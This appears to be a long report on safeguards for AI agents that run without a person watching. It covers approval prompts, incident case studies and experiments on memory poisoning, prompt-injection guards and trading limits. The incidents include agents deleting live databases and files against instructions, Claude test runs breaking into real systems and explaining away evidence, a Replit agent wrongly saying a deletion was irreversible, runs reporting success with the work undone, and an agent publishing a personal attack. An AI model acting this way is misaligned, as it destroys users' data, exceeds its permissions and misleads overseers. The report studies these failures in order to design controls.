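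Refusal is the safest option for irreversible actions, and it lets the agent continue with the rest of the job. Claude Code works roughly this way when it runs without a screen on which to ask for approval. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, and the software ends the run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The search for another route also needs limits. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, and an unattended agent needs the same distinction when nobody answers its request.

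Rules set in advance could reduce the number of requests, but people seem reluctant to commit to them. Before the day began, one group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. With an unattended agent, most of those decisions would have gone to the overnight queue. The group also blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, mostly because its members approved the others when asked. Some members were recruited later, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

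Reviewing everything the next morning works best when the agent has only prepared the work, as with the hiring agent that holds its rejection letters overnight. Research agents at the robotics company Nuro work overnight and have finished code changes ready for engineers to review by morning, and nothing depends on those changes until someone accepts them.

The order of the queue also affects whether staff catch a problem in time. In May 2018, Citigroup's monitoring software did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. They did not see that an exchange had rejected a large sale until the closing auction had ended. The matching purchase had partly gone through, and the firm lost $2.7 million. An agent's overnight queue should put the largest and least reversible requests first, so that the reader reaches them before getting tired.

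A company can also pay someone to be on call. Bainbridge's point about taking over applies, because a person woken at 2:00 a.m. knows nothing about the run. The staff on Citigroup's covering desk were already at work and still did not connect the alerts with the falling market. The alert should therefore include what the agent was asked to do, what it has done so far and how to stop it. Limiting the invoice agent to 20 emails an hour would also help, because it would send only ten in the half hour that someone might need to work out what was wrong.

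### The case for a few well-chosen requests

Supporters of human approval can reply that most of this evidence concerns constant prompts for minor actions, and that people would pay attention to a few requests about irreversible ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this idea by assuming that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In this model, asking more often makes the system less safe past a certain point. The model was run on scored agent actions without human reviewers, so it shows that the argument is coherent but doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

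Some evidence suggests that people review certain requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They are clearly reading the plans, though they probably reject many of them only because they want a different design. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

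Results were less encouraging for a third group in Yan's study, in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that overstepped. These participants answered fewer and better-chosen requests than those who reviewed all 18, yet they blocked 54% of the overreaching actions compared with 60%. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. Citigroup's trader also clicked through a final confirmation box that asked a single question about a very large sale and showed the total plainly, perhaps because it came straight after a pop-up with 711 alerts.

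Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer service are irreversible, although a model classified the actions with incomplete information about what customers' systems do. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a night and requests approval for the irreversible ones would make about four requests. But the rate depends heavily on the job. Every email the invoice agent sends is irreversible, so requesting approval for each one could mean 200 requests.

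The owner could instead approve the night's reminders as one batch, as Claude Code users approve a plan. The request could show that the agent is about to send 190 reminders, up from 35 the night before, and that 60 of the 190 customers have no balance due. An owner who knows roughly what a normal night looks like would have a good chance of spotting the problem, as the Citigroup trader did on seeing the wrong position.

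## Incidents and field reports from deployed AI agents

Several of the best-known accidents with AI agents happened during a session with a user, so they provide less evidence about unattended runs. They are still useful, because a safeguard that fails with the user present is unlikely to do better when the user is away. Failures of unattended agents are often less visible, and in many of them the agent stopped doing its job and nobody noticed.

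### Accidents with a user nearby

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs the code. He had worked with the agent for nine days and had told it to freeze the code. The agent deleted a live database during the freeze, according to Nolan (2025) in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Lemkin found the data gone when he returned to the project, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on blogs.ua.es.

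The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and evidently no software blocked commands that violated it. The agent also wrongly claimed that it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, and Replit did recover the data.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS when it found a credential in the code, used it to access the company's live database, and deleted the database and its backups (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a command, understand it and stop it, so having someone watch the agent would hardly have helped. The company could have prevented the loss by using a credential without permission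 to delete the database, or recovered the data from a backup the agent couldn't reach.

On 4 November 2026, a law professor at the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that he got them back only because Dropbox kept older versions where Claude could not delete them. Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. At that speed, a hard cap of 100 deletions would have stopped the agent in about a fifth of a second.

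In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, began deleting her inbox without asking for confirmation, although she had told it to ask. The case falls between attended and unattended use because Yue noticed the deletions but was not at the computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying she "had to RUN to my Mac Mini like I was defusing a bomb". She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, but she said it lost her original instruction in the real one.

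Yue was awake and close enough to run to the computer and stop the agent. If the agent had started at 2:00 a.m., it could have finished before she woke up. A kill switch that worked from her phone would have let her stop it from where she was, but only a limit on deletions would have protected the inbox while she slept.

### Incidents with nobody watching

The best-documented cases involving unattended agents come from Anthropic's tests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has it attempt hacking exercises against fictional targets. In four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

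The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no messages from a person. In one, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour before the repository's security system removed it. Only one run ended because the model concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. In another incident, the model broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task, which suggests that unattended agents need a way to end their own runs.

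Nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner was monitoring the logs in real time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff found the first three incidents, the earliest from April, only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted them to search old transcripts. The search missed the fourth incident, from January, which was discovered in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

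Anthropic's view of the cause also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Both accounts support isolating tests from the internet, since Anthropic believes that doing so as intended would have prevented the incidents. But isolation is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Claude internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

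Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July report. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious package because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Checks on unattended agents should therefore examine what the agent does and give little weight to its explanation. These results probably overstate how well the live monitors work, because Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

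Unlike in ordinary use, the models in these runs had been told to attack something, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards it normally ships. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed than of what an agent sorting email is likely to do.

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code change. Shambaugh describes the attack in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Longterm Wiki records a second post complaining of "gatekeeping" and, later that day, a third in which the agent admitted breaking the project's code of conduct. The agent also apologised to Shambaugh.

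This account comes mainly from the target, who at first did not know who owned the agent, so it does not rule out that a person encouraged the attack. If nobody did, a stranger's ordinary refusal triggered the attack, and the agent's standing permission to publish allowed it to go out. Limiting how often the agent could post would not have prevented the attack, which took only one post.

| Incident | What started the run | Person present? | How long it lasted | What ended it | Missing control |
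|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | User's session | Yes, though he returned to find the damage | Unknown | The deletion was complete | Pre-action check enforcing the freeze |
| PocketOS database | Routine coding task | Unclear | 9 seconds | The deletion was complete | Narrow credentials; backups out of reach |
| Yue's inbox | Task set by the user | Awake, but away from the computer | Until she reached the computer | The user | Hard cap on deletions; remote kill switch |
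| Claude test runs | Scheduled evaluation by staff | No | About 10–34 hours each | One model stopped itself; no person stopped any run | Network isolation; live monitoring |
| Matplotlib post | Rejected code change | Apparently not | Three posts | The agent backed down after complaints | Pre-action check on publishing |

In at least three of these cases, the only safeguard was what the agent had been told. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, Yue told hers to ask first, and Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access. The developer who lost 48,000 files had also given a clear instruction. A person watching the agent can repeat an instruction it ignores, though often too late. In an unattended run, any important rule has to be enforced by software that the agent cannot change, so that the rule holds even if the agent forgets it.

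### Runs that never start

Orbyt is a small software company that Justin Bartak runs largely with AI agents. It starts many of its jobs through GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs on schedules and triggers. Bartak's *The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm* (2026) describes what happened when Orbyt's budget for the service ran out on 31 August 2026. The jobs did not start, and neither did the alarms that should have reported this, because the alarms depended on the same budget.

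A dead-man's switch outside GitHub caught the outage when a regular signal did not arrive. *Zero to Scale* (Bartak, 2026) reports that Bartak decided two days later to accept the blackout at the end of each month for now. This is a reasonable choice for a company with no paying customers. But the outage began with a hard cap, which is meant to be a safety measure, and the alarm should never share a capped budget with the agent.

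A schedule can also stop without any fault. GitHub disables scheduled jobs in a public repository (a project's shared store of code) after 60 days without activity there. No run fails, so the project's page still shows the green badge from the last successful run. Mikhalev (2026), in *Scheduled Workflows Fail Silently*, describes a program he wrote to find such jobs, which was monitoring 526 schedules in 122 repositories on 23 November. It checks each job's timetable against its last start time and reports any job that is overdue. Most of these jobs run ordinary software rather than AI agents, but an agent on the same scheduler would stop in the same way. An agent that only reads and reports may be especially likely to be disabled, since its runs leave no activity in the repository.

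Triggers can fail when the service that sends them has a fault. *GitHub Actions Is Having One of the Worst Days in Its History* (Kernel Pryanic, 2026) reports that during an outage on 6 August 2026, GitHub was processing only about 15% of the messages that announce events to other programs, so most code changes started nothing. The day before, a 52-minute fault had delayed every new job for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, according to Pulsetic's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026). Cursor (2026), a competitor, reports that another GitHub fault on 17 August disrupted its own agents, including its automations, for about six hours. An owner who had chosen Cursor to avoid depending on GitHub's agents would still have been affected by that fault.

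### Runs that end normally with the work undone

A run can also start on time, finish without an error and achieve nothing. net-sentinel's *your monitoring ate your messages* (2026) describes a group of agents that sent each other tasks through inboxes. A periodic wake-up, running on a cheaper model, had instructions to check the inboxes, act on any messages and mark them done. The wake-ups ran in separate sessions and could not pass anything on to the agent that needed it, but they marked the messages done anyway. The tasks disappeared from the inboxes while the system reported no problems, until a person noticed the failure for the third time in a week.

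OpenClaw avoids this fault by running wake-ups in the main session by default, but a separate session is safer and cheaper if something checks the handover.

rulestack's *Every step green, queue still growing* describes a five-step system for republishing articles. The four steps that ran on schedules reported success for 72 hours while seven articles sat in the queue. The fifth step depended on a browser tab, so it had no status to report. Counting the articles in the queue would have revealed the problem on the first day.

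An agent's silence can be hard to interpret, even for the people who designed it. GitHub (2026) describes a read-only agent that inspects the structure of its code and reports nothing when it finds nothing. In one run, the network blocked three of the agent's eight requests, but the run still counted as a success with nothing to report. Those requests may not have mattered, but a report of "nothing found" should include how much the agent managed to inspect.

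Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, suspects that failures like these explain many boasts about agents that work alone for days. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that the code often turns out to be broken without its owner realising. His evidence is mutation testing, in which a developer plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. If the tests miss the planted faults, they will probably miss real ones too. The projects Gorman has looked at may not be typical, but any owner can copy his method. The owner of the invoice agent could add a fictitious customer who has already paid and see whether the agent sends a reminder.

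### Costs that grow unseen

Agents can waste money while doing what their owners asked. After Dan Holloran, a developer whose scheduled agents work on his code, made his repositories private, he used up a month's allowance of automated testing in 11 days. Every change an agent proposes triggers tests, so the testing bill grows with the agent's output. This bill appears in a different account from the cost of the model. The blog tianpan.co (2026) warns that if an agent works under its owner's name, the records attribute its spending to a person. Labelling each job as an agent's when it starts would prevent this.

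A spending cap may also stop an agent later than its owner expects. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports that test agents with a limit of one cent each stopped only after their estimated usage had reached about 48 cents and 40 cents. The software stopped each agent after detecting that it had crossed the limit, so it was a circuit breaker rather than a hard cap. A hard cap would set aside the most that the next step could cost and block the step if too little remained.

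The overshoot looks enormous because the limit was so small. If it came from a single expensive step, a similar step would exceed a $5 budget by only 10%. But if 20 agents shared that budget, each could start such a step just before the budget ran out, and total spending could reach about $14.50.

### Where to put the dead-man's switch

A dead-man's switch raises an alert when an expected signal does not arrive. In *Your nightly AI agent didn't run last night* (2026), Oren Vasquez, who offers a monitoring service of this kind, recommends sending the signal only after a check has confirmed that the run produced real work. A signal sent at the start shows only that the scheduler is working.

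For the invoice agent, a separate program could send the signal before the 3:00 deadline only if the reconciliation check shows that the night's emails match the overdue invoices. If no invoices were overdue, the program should confirm that the list was empty and still send the signal, so that the lack of emails is not mistaken for a failure.

| Failure | Would a missing start signal reveal it? | Would a signal after verified output reveal it? |
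|---|---|---|
| Orbyt's budget ran out | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub disabled an inactive schedule | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub dropped triggers | Not without an expected event | Yes, if the owner sends regular test events |
| Wake-ups marked messages as done | No | Yes, if the check looks for the finished task |
| Articles stayed in the queue | No | Yes, if the check looks for published articles |
| Agent overspent | No | Only if the check also reads the bill |

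Agents that run on triggers are the hardest to monitor. A nightly agent that hasn't reported by 3:00 is late, but an agent that answers customer complaints may be silent because nobody has complained. The owner can send a test complaint every hour so that there is a regular response to expect. Costs are also hard to monitor, since an agent can do all its work correctly and still spend five times too much.

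With a single alarm for every kind of failure, the owner knows that something went wrong but not whether the agent never started or did the work badly. Mikhalev uses two reports, one on whether each job started and another on whether it passed. Someone with hundreds of jobs will probably want both, but one alarm is enough for a single invoice agent.

The switch must also run on a separate system from the jobs it watches. One switch, described in the newsletter Bashmatica, ran on GitHub's scheduler, which also started the jobs it was watching. When GitHub ran late, the switch could not distinguish a late job from a broken one. Bartak's alarms had the same weakness, but worse, because they stopped altogether.

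### What ordinary use looks like

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of scheduled agents in use. Five times a day, starting at 1:05 a.m., a small computer in Holloran's home runs Claude Code on eight repositories. A coordinating agent lists the work in a fixed order of priority, beginning with anything that is broken, and gives each task to a separate worker agent.

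A worker writes the code, runs the tests and sends the changes to another model for review. The reviewer sees only the changes and none of the worker's reasoning, because Holloran found that a model reviewing its own work in the same conversation mostly agrees with itself. The worker keeps fixing faults until the reviewer finds none. It then submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal that somebody must accept before the changes become part of the project. Holloran gets the request only after the automatic tests pass.

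The agents use an account that can propose changes but not accept them. One run in November produced 36 pull requests, and Holloran accepted 33 within a few hours. If that took him four hours, he spent about seven minutes on each. People readily approve agents' requests, so the high acceptance rate is weak evidence of the code's quality, but the tests and the second model had at least checked the code first.

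Holloran's agents have also written 98 notes about things that went wrong and how to avoid them, some of which correct earlier notes. *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes one fault that closely fits the silent pattern. When Claude Code ran without a screen, it stopped background workers after ten minutes by default. The workers hadn't submitted anything by then, but the run still ended with a success code. Holloran raised the limit to 90 minutes and now searches the error log for the message that indicates this fault. Runs are at least four hours apart, so a stuck run still ends well before the next one begins.

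This setup runs Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, so it relies on other controls. Holloran's software discards comments from strangers and bots before the agents read them. If a task began with outside text, such as a user's complaint, the worker cannot submit the change directly, and the coordinating agent submits it only after a script confirms that the change doesn't touch certain sensitive files. The computer holds no credentials for his live systems.

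Holloran acknowledges that his controls can stop a worker that hostile text has misled, but not one that an attacker fully controls, because every worker can read whatever the computer's user account can read. For months, he was also logged in on that machine under his own name, as the person who accepts changes. An agent under an attacker's control could have used that login to bypass the human review on which the whole design depends.

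Others use much the same arrangement. Allen Hutchison's agents sort reported problems, plan solutions and write code overnight, but leave the final step to a person (Hutchison, *The Agent That Never Merges*, 2026). GitHub limits one of its daily agents to cleaning up a single file per run, so a reviewer can read the file properly and a bad run can't damage any others (GitHub, *Agent of the Day*, 2026).

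Agents' run times vary widely. GitHub had 236 agent workflows in May 2026, and the agent that reviews their performance each day took 10.7 minutes on the run that GitHub described. Holloran's workers get up to 90 minutes, and some of Anthropic's test runs lasted more than a day. No single time limit would suit all of these, so an owner has to set one based on how long the agent's past runs took.

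### Why there is no failure rate

Several organisations count incidents, but hardly anyone counts successful runs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, and its list can include only cases that someone made public or reported. Waxell's *GitHub's AI Agent Crisis* (2026), also from a vendor, reports that pull requests opened by agents rose from 4 million in September 2025 to more than 17 million by March 2026. Cyera's case count and Waxell's pull request count cannot be combined into a meaningful incident rate, because most pull requests have no chance of deleting a database and most deletions do not involve a pull request.

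Known cases probably also overrepresent attended use and sudden damage. A user who watches an agent delete a database has a dramatic story and a transcript to prove it. If an agent skips its work for a week, the company running it may not notice, and has little reason to tell anyone if it does. Anthropic might not have found its own incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

Incident records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), partly written by an AI system, wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. A count of unrecoverable losses that included this entry would be too high by one.

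In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate cannot be applied to an agent that answers email, because the runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and the search covered every run that might have had internet access, including many that may not have had it.

GitHub's *Daily Agentic Workflow Audit* (2026) counts ordinary runs. On one afternoon in June 2026, 42 of GitHub's 47 completed agent runs succeeded, close to the usual 89% to 91%. About one run in ten therefore needs a retry or some attention, which is useful to know when planning. However, the audit covers only the failures that the software detected, and would count a run like net-sentinel's as a success.

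An owner can keep a similar count for a single agent, but it takes many clean runs to show that failures are rare. Suppose Yue had tested her agent once a day for three weeks. Even if the agent failed on 13% of runs, it would have had about a 5% chance of passing all 21 tests. To rule out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence, she would have needed about 300 clean runs, or ten months of daily tests, in an inbox that resembled her real one.

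## Controlled experiments with AI agents

In an experiment, researchers can run the same job many times and change one thing, so they can see what would have happened with a different control in place. Incident reports can rarely show this. Several groups ran such experiments with AI agents in 2026, mostly to study how agents handle false information or how limits affect trading agents. However, no published experiment seems to compare the same agent with and without a person watching, the comparison that matters most for unattended agents.

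### False claims read in the background

OpenClaw's background runs share the user's conversation by default, so what the agent reads during them can remain there when the user returns. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false claims from these runs affect the agent's later advice.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and put misleading posts on it. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during wake-ups. The nine scenarios covered software, finance and academic research. The software posts recommended program versions with known security holes, the finance posts promoted the riskier of two fictional cryptocurrency services, and the research posts cited papers that don't exist. The posts contained no hidden commands, so a filter that looks for commands would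 probably have let them through. The researchers then gave each agent an ordinary task on the same subject, and an AI judge decided whether the agent had acted on the false claim.

In the first test, the task came straight after the wake-up, in the same conversation. When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, the claims misled the "bold" agent 61% of the time and the "skeptical" one 17%. The average for all five agents was about 47%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status, which is worrying because one person can fake agreement by using several accounts. Giving the agents an optional web search tool lowered the average only to about 44%.

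In the second test, the researchers started a new conversation before setting the task, so a claim could carry over only through the agent's saved notes. They varied how the user asked the agent to keep notes at the end of the first conversation.

| User's request | False claim saved | Agent misled later | Misled later, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% |
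| Polite request to save what it learned | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% |
| Request to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 42% |

None of these requests mentioned the false post. A user who wanted a record of the day's work would have saved the claim without knowing it was there.

Both tests sent the agent directly to the misleading post. In a third test, the agent browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was misleading. Even with the strongest request, it saved the post's claim only 29% of the time, and the claim later misled it in 18% of runs, or 11% with web search. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how an agent that skims a busy inbox would behave.

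Zhang and colleagues blame the shared conversation and suggest running wake-ups in a separate one, but they didn't test that fix. The fix would fail if the separate run could still write to the notes that the main agent loads. They also didn't test what happens when a user asks the agent to read the same post, so their experiment shows that background reading can mislead an agent, but not that it is riskier than reading on request.

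The exact percentages apply to one small model, which also served as the judge, although the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand. They used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A later update removes a wake-up from the conversation's transcript when the agent has nothing to report. This should help, but the agent still processes outside text in the user's conversation by default.

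### Runs started by a person and by a schedule

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing attended and unattended runs. It tested OpenClaw agents on outside text containing false claims meant to enter the agents' memory and distort a later task. In half the trials, a user's message started the run in which the agent read the text, and in the other half a schedule did.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no defence, the attack worked in 50 of 60 user-started trials and 47 of 60 scheduled ones. This suggests that a timer does not by itself make an agent much easier or harder to fool. The difference could easily be chance, though with so few trials the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. A more important limitation is that nobody supervised the agent in either group, so the study can't show how many attacks a person watching would have caught.

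The same study tested something close to the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It split the agent into parts. The part that read outside text could not act, and the part that acted saw only trusted notes. A gatekeeper moved a claim into the trusted notes only after checking it against what was already there. Across four models, this reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agents still completed 458 of the 480 legitimate tasks.

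The gatekeeper was essential. When the researchers removed it and copied everything into the trusted notes, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded. Moving the invoice agent's inbox reading to a separate run would therefore achieve little if that run could pass along a "new" bank account number unchecked. The prototype enforces the split through each part's instructions and tool permissions, so the study doesn't show how well the split would hold if an attacker took over one of the parts.

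Other studies have let agents run alone without a comparison group. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session that started automatically after the user had been away for 30 minutes. The session's policy allowed inspection, reports and reversible maintenance but prohibited payments and publishing. A single session shows that such a policy is workable but is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, where scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. People noticed the failures and restarted jobs or told the agents to check their email, so most of the seemingly independent actions still involved a person. Even after the researchers fixed the setup, the agents rarely took initiative without explicit instructions.

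The missing experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign identical runs to be watched by a person or left unwatched, then count the harmful actions that took effect in each group. The difference might be small, since the paid testers in Anthropic's approval study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Detecting a small difference in rare events would take a large number of runs, and a person would have to watch half of them.

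### The price of blocking actions

Researchers have done more work comparing runs with and without limits. A pre-action check should stop harmful actions and allow useful ones, so an experiment has to count both the harmful actions stopped and the useful ones allowed.

*CT0* (2026) reports such a test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. Without a guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts, and the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks when it was not under attack. One version of the guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. Another allowed only 2 successful attacks, and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed text filter blocked the most attacks, stopping all of them, but the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 tasks it attempted under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

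A check can also stop one harmful action but miss a similar one. Ma and colleagues tested existing defences, including one that examines each action before the agent takes it. This defence stopped all 30 attempts to make the agent copy emails to an outsider, but 28 of 30 attempts to do the same with chat posts succeeded, as many as with no defence.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated exchange to examine the cost of limits in more detail. Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes, making one decision a minute. In some sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (units of trade) as cheaply as possible. In others, it acted as a market maker, which keeps offers to buy and sell open at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

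The researchers compared sessions without limits to sessions with one of two pre-action checks. The simpler check tested each order separately and rejected any that was too large, spread the agent's offers over too many prices, or would trade with the agent's own earlier orders. The stricter check added a cap on the total size of the agent's open orders. In half the sessions, the prompt also included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

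Neither model set off an alert while buying. As market makers, they sometimes traded with themselves, which can make a market look busier than it is. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without limits or a reminder, and in 2 of 30 with the reminder alone. With the stricter check it never did, but it still submitted 16 such orders, which the check rejected.

The stricter check also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 63 broke the rule against quoting at too many prices, which was unrelated to any alert the models caused. An owner who reads the rejection log can find a rule like this and loosen it. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and reminding it about conduct also made it trade less, with no detectable benefit.

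Nandi and colleagues point out that a limit can make an alarm useless. If the invoice agent's hard cap stops it at 200 emails, an alarm set for 300 will never sound, however badly the agent behaves. The owner should therefore count the emails the agent tried to send as well as those it sent.

They also ran ordinary trading programs under the same limits. A throttle on accounts that cancelled most of their orders reduced a large, legitimate market maker's trading volume by 9%. The cap on open orders did not reduce its volume at the normal setting, but halving the cap shut it out of the market almost entirely. A cap can suddenly block much more legitimate work once it falls below what the work requires, so an owner should check the agent's activity on its busiest legitimate night before setting the cap.

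### Trading agents with no fast stop

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 AI trading agent designs published in academic papers. They gave each design full, partial or no credit on nine requirements.

| Requirement | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice early signs of a crash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Halt trading without waiting for the model | 0 | 3 | 12 |
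| Contain losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recover after a crash | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Check the sources of market news | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Resist instructions planted in the input | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Control the use of tools | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Protect stored memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Contain an agent that an attacker has taken over | 2 | 7 | 6 |

All nine full ratings went to designs that leave out the risky feature, such as long-term memory, rather than to designs that protect it.

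The researchers also read the code of the seven designs that had released it, because a paper can omit a control that the software has. None of the seven enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model, and one lacked the risk agent that its paper described. All seven are research prototypes that could not send orders to a broker. The missing limits become dangerous when somebody connects one to a real account. RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule already require such limits for conventional trading programs.

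The best-known design, TradingAgents, has several AI agents debate each trade. In five runs at its fastest settings, it typically took more than 240 seconds to decide. The steepest part of the 2010 flash crash lasted a few minutes, so a decision started when it began would have arrived at about the time it ended. The delay may not matter for an investor who trades once a day, but it makes the model too slow to serve as its own emergency stop.

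To see what harm the missing controls might cause, the researchers first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline about a fraud investigation. Two models sold in every case and the third in 77% of cases, and they usually sold all the shares. The researchers then placed up to 800 agents that followed this measured behavior in a simulated market, where each agent made a decision every 240 seconds.

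With 200 agents based on DeepSeek's model, the false headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs. These agents held 60,000 shares in total, and all of them sold within four minutes. In the same market, a program that sold 120,000 shares, but more slowly, over ten minutes, caused a fall of only 2.6%.

The next table shows the average deepest fall with 400 of these agents. The slow sale is the 120,000-share program, and the outside crash comes from a larger program that resembles the one in 2010.

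| Setup | False headline | Slow sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Headline needs a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits on holdings and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange's own pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The automatic halt was a circuit breaker that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It worked in all three situations because the price triggered it, without any input from the model. Requiring a second source worked only against the headline, where success was guaranteed because the researchers had invented the headline and no second source existed. The exchange's pause, modelled on limit up-limit down, never started after the headline because the agents' sales were spread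 over four minutes and the average price that sets the band fell as they sold.

In calm markets, when nothing was wrong, the halt still stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. A less sensitive threshold lowered these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the hard limits, a halt at that threshold kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

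The action a limit triggered was crucial. The hard limits made an agent stop trading once it had lost 3%. When the researchers replaced this with a rule that sold the agent's shares at the same point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits. An invoice agent could have a smaller version of this problem if its circuit breaker responded to bounced emails by sending a correction to every customer, because the corrections could bounce too.

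Faster models would not have solved the problem, since the outside crash deepened to 35.9% when the agents decided every 60 seconds. Spreading out their decisions helped more. When decision cycles varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 agents still did so in 97%. Owners of many scheduled agents can easily do the same by staggering start times instead of starting every agent at 2:00.

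These results depend on a simulated market in which the researchers chose how strongly prices react to sales. The agents mostly followed a table of the models' earlier answers. In 15 runs, however, one of the models made live decisions after the headline, and the market crashed as often as the table had predicted.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Many unattended systems divide a job among several agents, as Holloran's does with its coordinator and workers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

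In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and nobody without sepsis, would have averaged $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

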